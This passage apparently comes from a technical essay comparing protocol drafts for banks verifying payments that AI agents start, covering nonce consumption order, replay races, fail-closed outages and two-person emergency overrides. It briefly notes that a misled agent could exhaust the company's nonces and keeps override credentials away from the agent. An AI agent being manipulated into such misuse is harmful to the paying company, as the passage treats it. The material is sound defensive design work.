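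The drafts differ on when to use up a nonce. In Schrock's challenge draft, the bank claims it before verifying the evidence, so that two servers cannot both accept the same request. In Thallapelly's draft, the bank records it only after every check has passed. Otherwise an attacker could copy a token in transit, alter one character and submit the altered copy. The copy would fail but still use up the nonce, and the bank would then refuse the genuine token as a replay. In Schrock's newer boundary draft, the nonce is also used up only after the verifier has confirmed that the evidence is authentic and answers this challenge.

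Waiting could also let two copies of a request pass, because Thallapelly's procedure looks for the nonce in one step, records it in a later one, and does not require the recording step to reject a duplicate. A bank can avoid both problems by verifying the agent's signature first, then checking and recording the nonce in one indivisible step, and only then checking the proof, which takes a lot of computation. The signature has to cover the whole request, including the evidence, so that an outsider cannot use up the company's nonces, though a misled agent still can.

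Under fail-closed rules, an outage of the company's proving machine also stops any payment that needs a proof, so an attacker can disrupt the company by disabling that machine. The attacker might also do this to force payments onto a weaker fallback, such as a signed statement that the bank accepts whenever a proof is late. Thallapelly forbids a verifier from accepting a failed token on weaker terms, and the bank should apply the same rule to missing evidence. To keep payments running during an outage, the company can keep a second proving machine, or the bank can accept either a proof or a quote, provided that each would be good enough alone.

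Some payments, such as a hospital's payment for oxygen, can't wait for a failed proving machine to be repaired, so somebody needs a way to pay without the proof. Schrock's boundary draft requires the relying party to document such emergency routes but doesn't describe how to build one. It does define conditions that would suit an override: at least two different people must approve (two keys belonging to the same person count as one), no approver may start the request or carry it out, and the approval works only once.

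The bank should tie each override to a single action digest, let it expire within minutes and cap the amount. The agent must not hold any credential that can start an override. The payment should still pass through the same enforcement point, so that the sanctions list, the replay store and the running total still apply. Once the proving machine is back, the company should run the matching program on the payment, because discovering a "fail" the same afternoon leaves some chance of recovering the money. The bank should also count its overrides. If 30 of every 1,000 large payments use one, attackers will concentrate on persuading two people to approve a payment, and the bank needs to find out why the proofs are failing.
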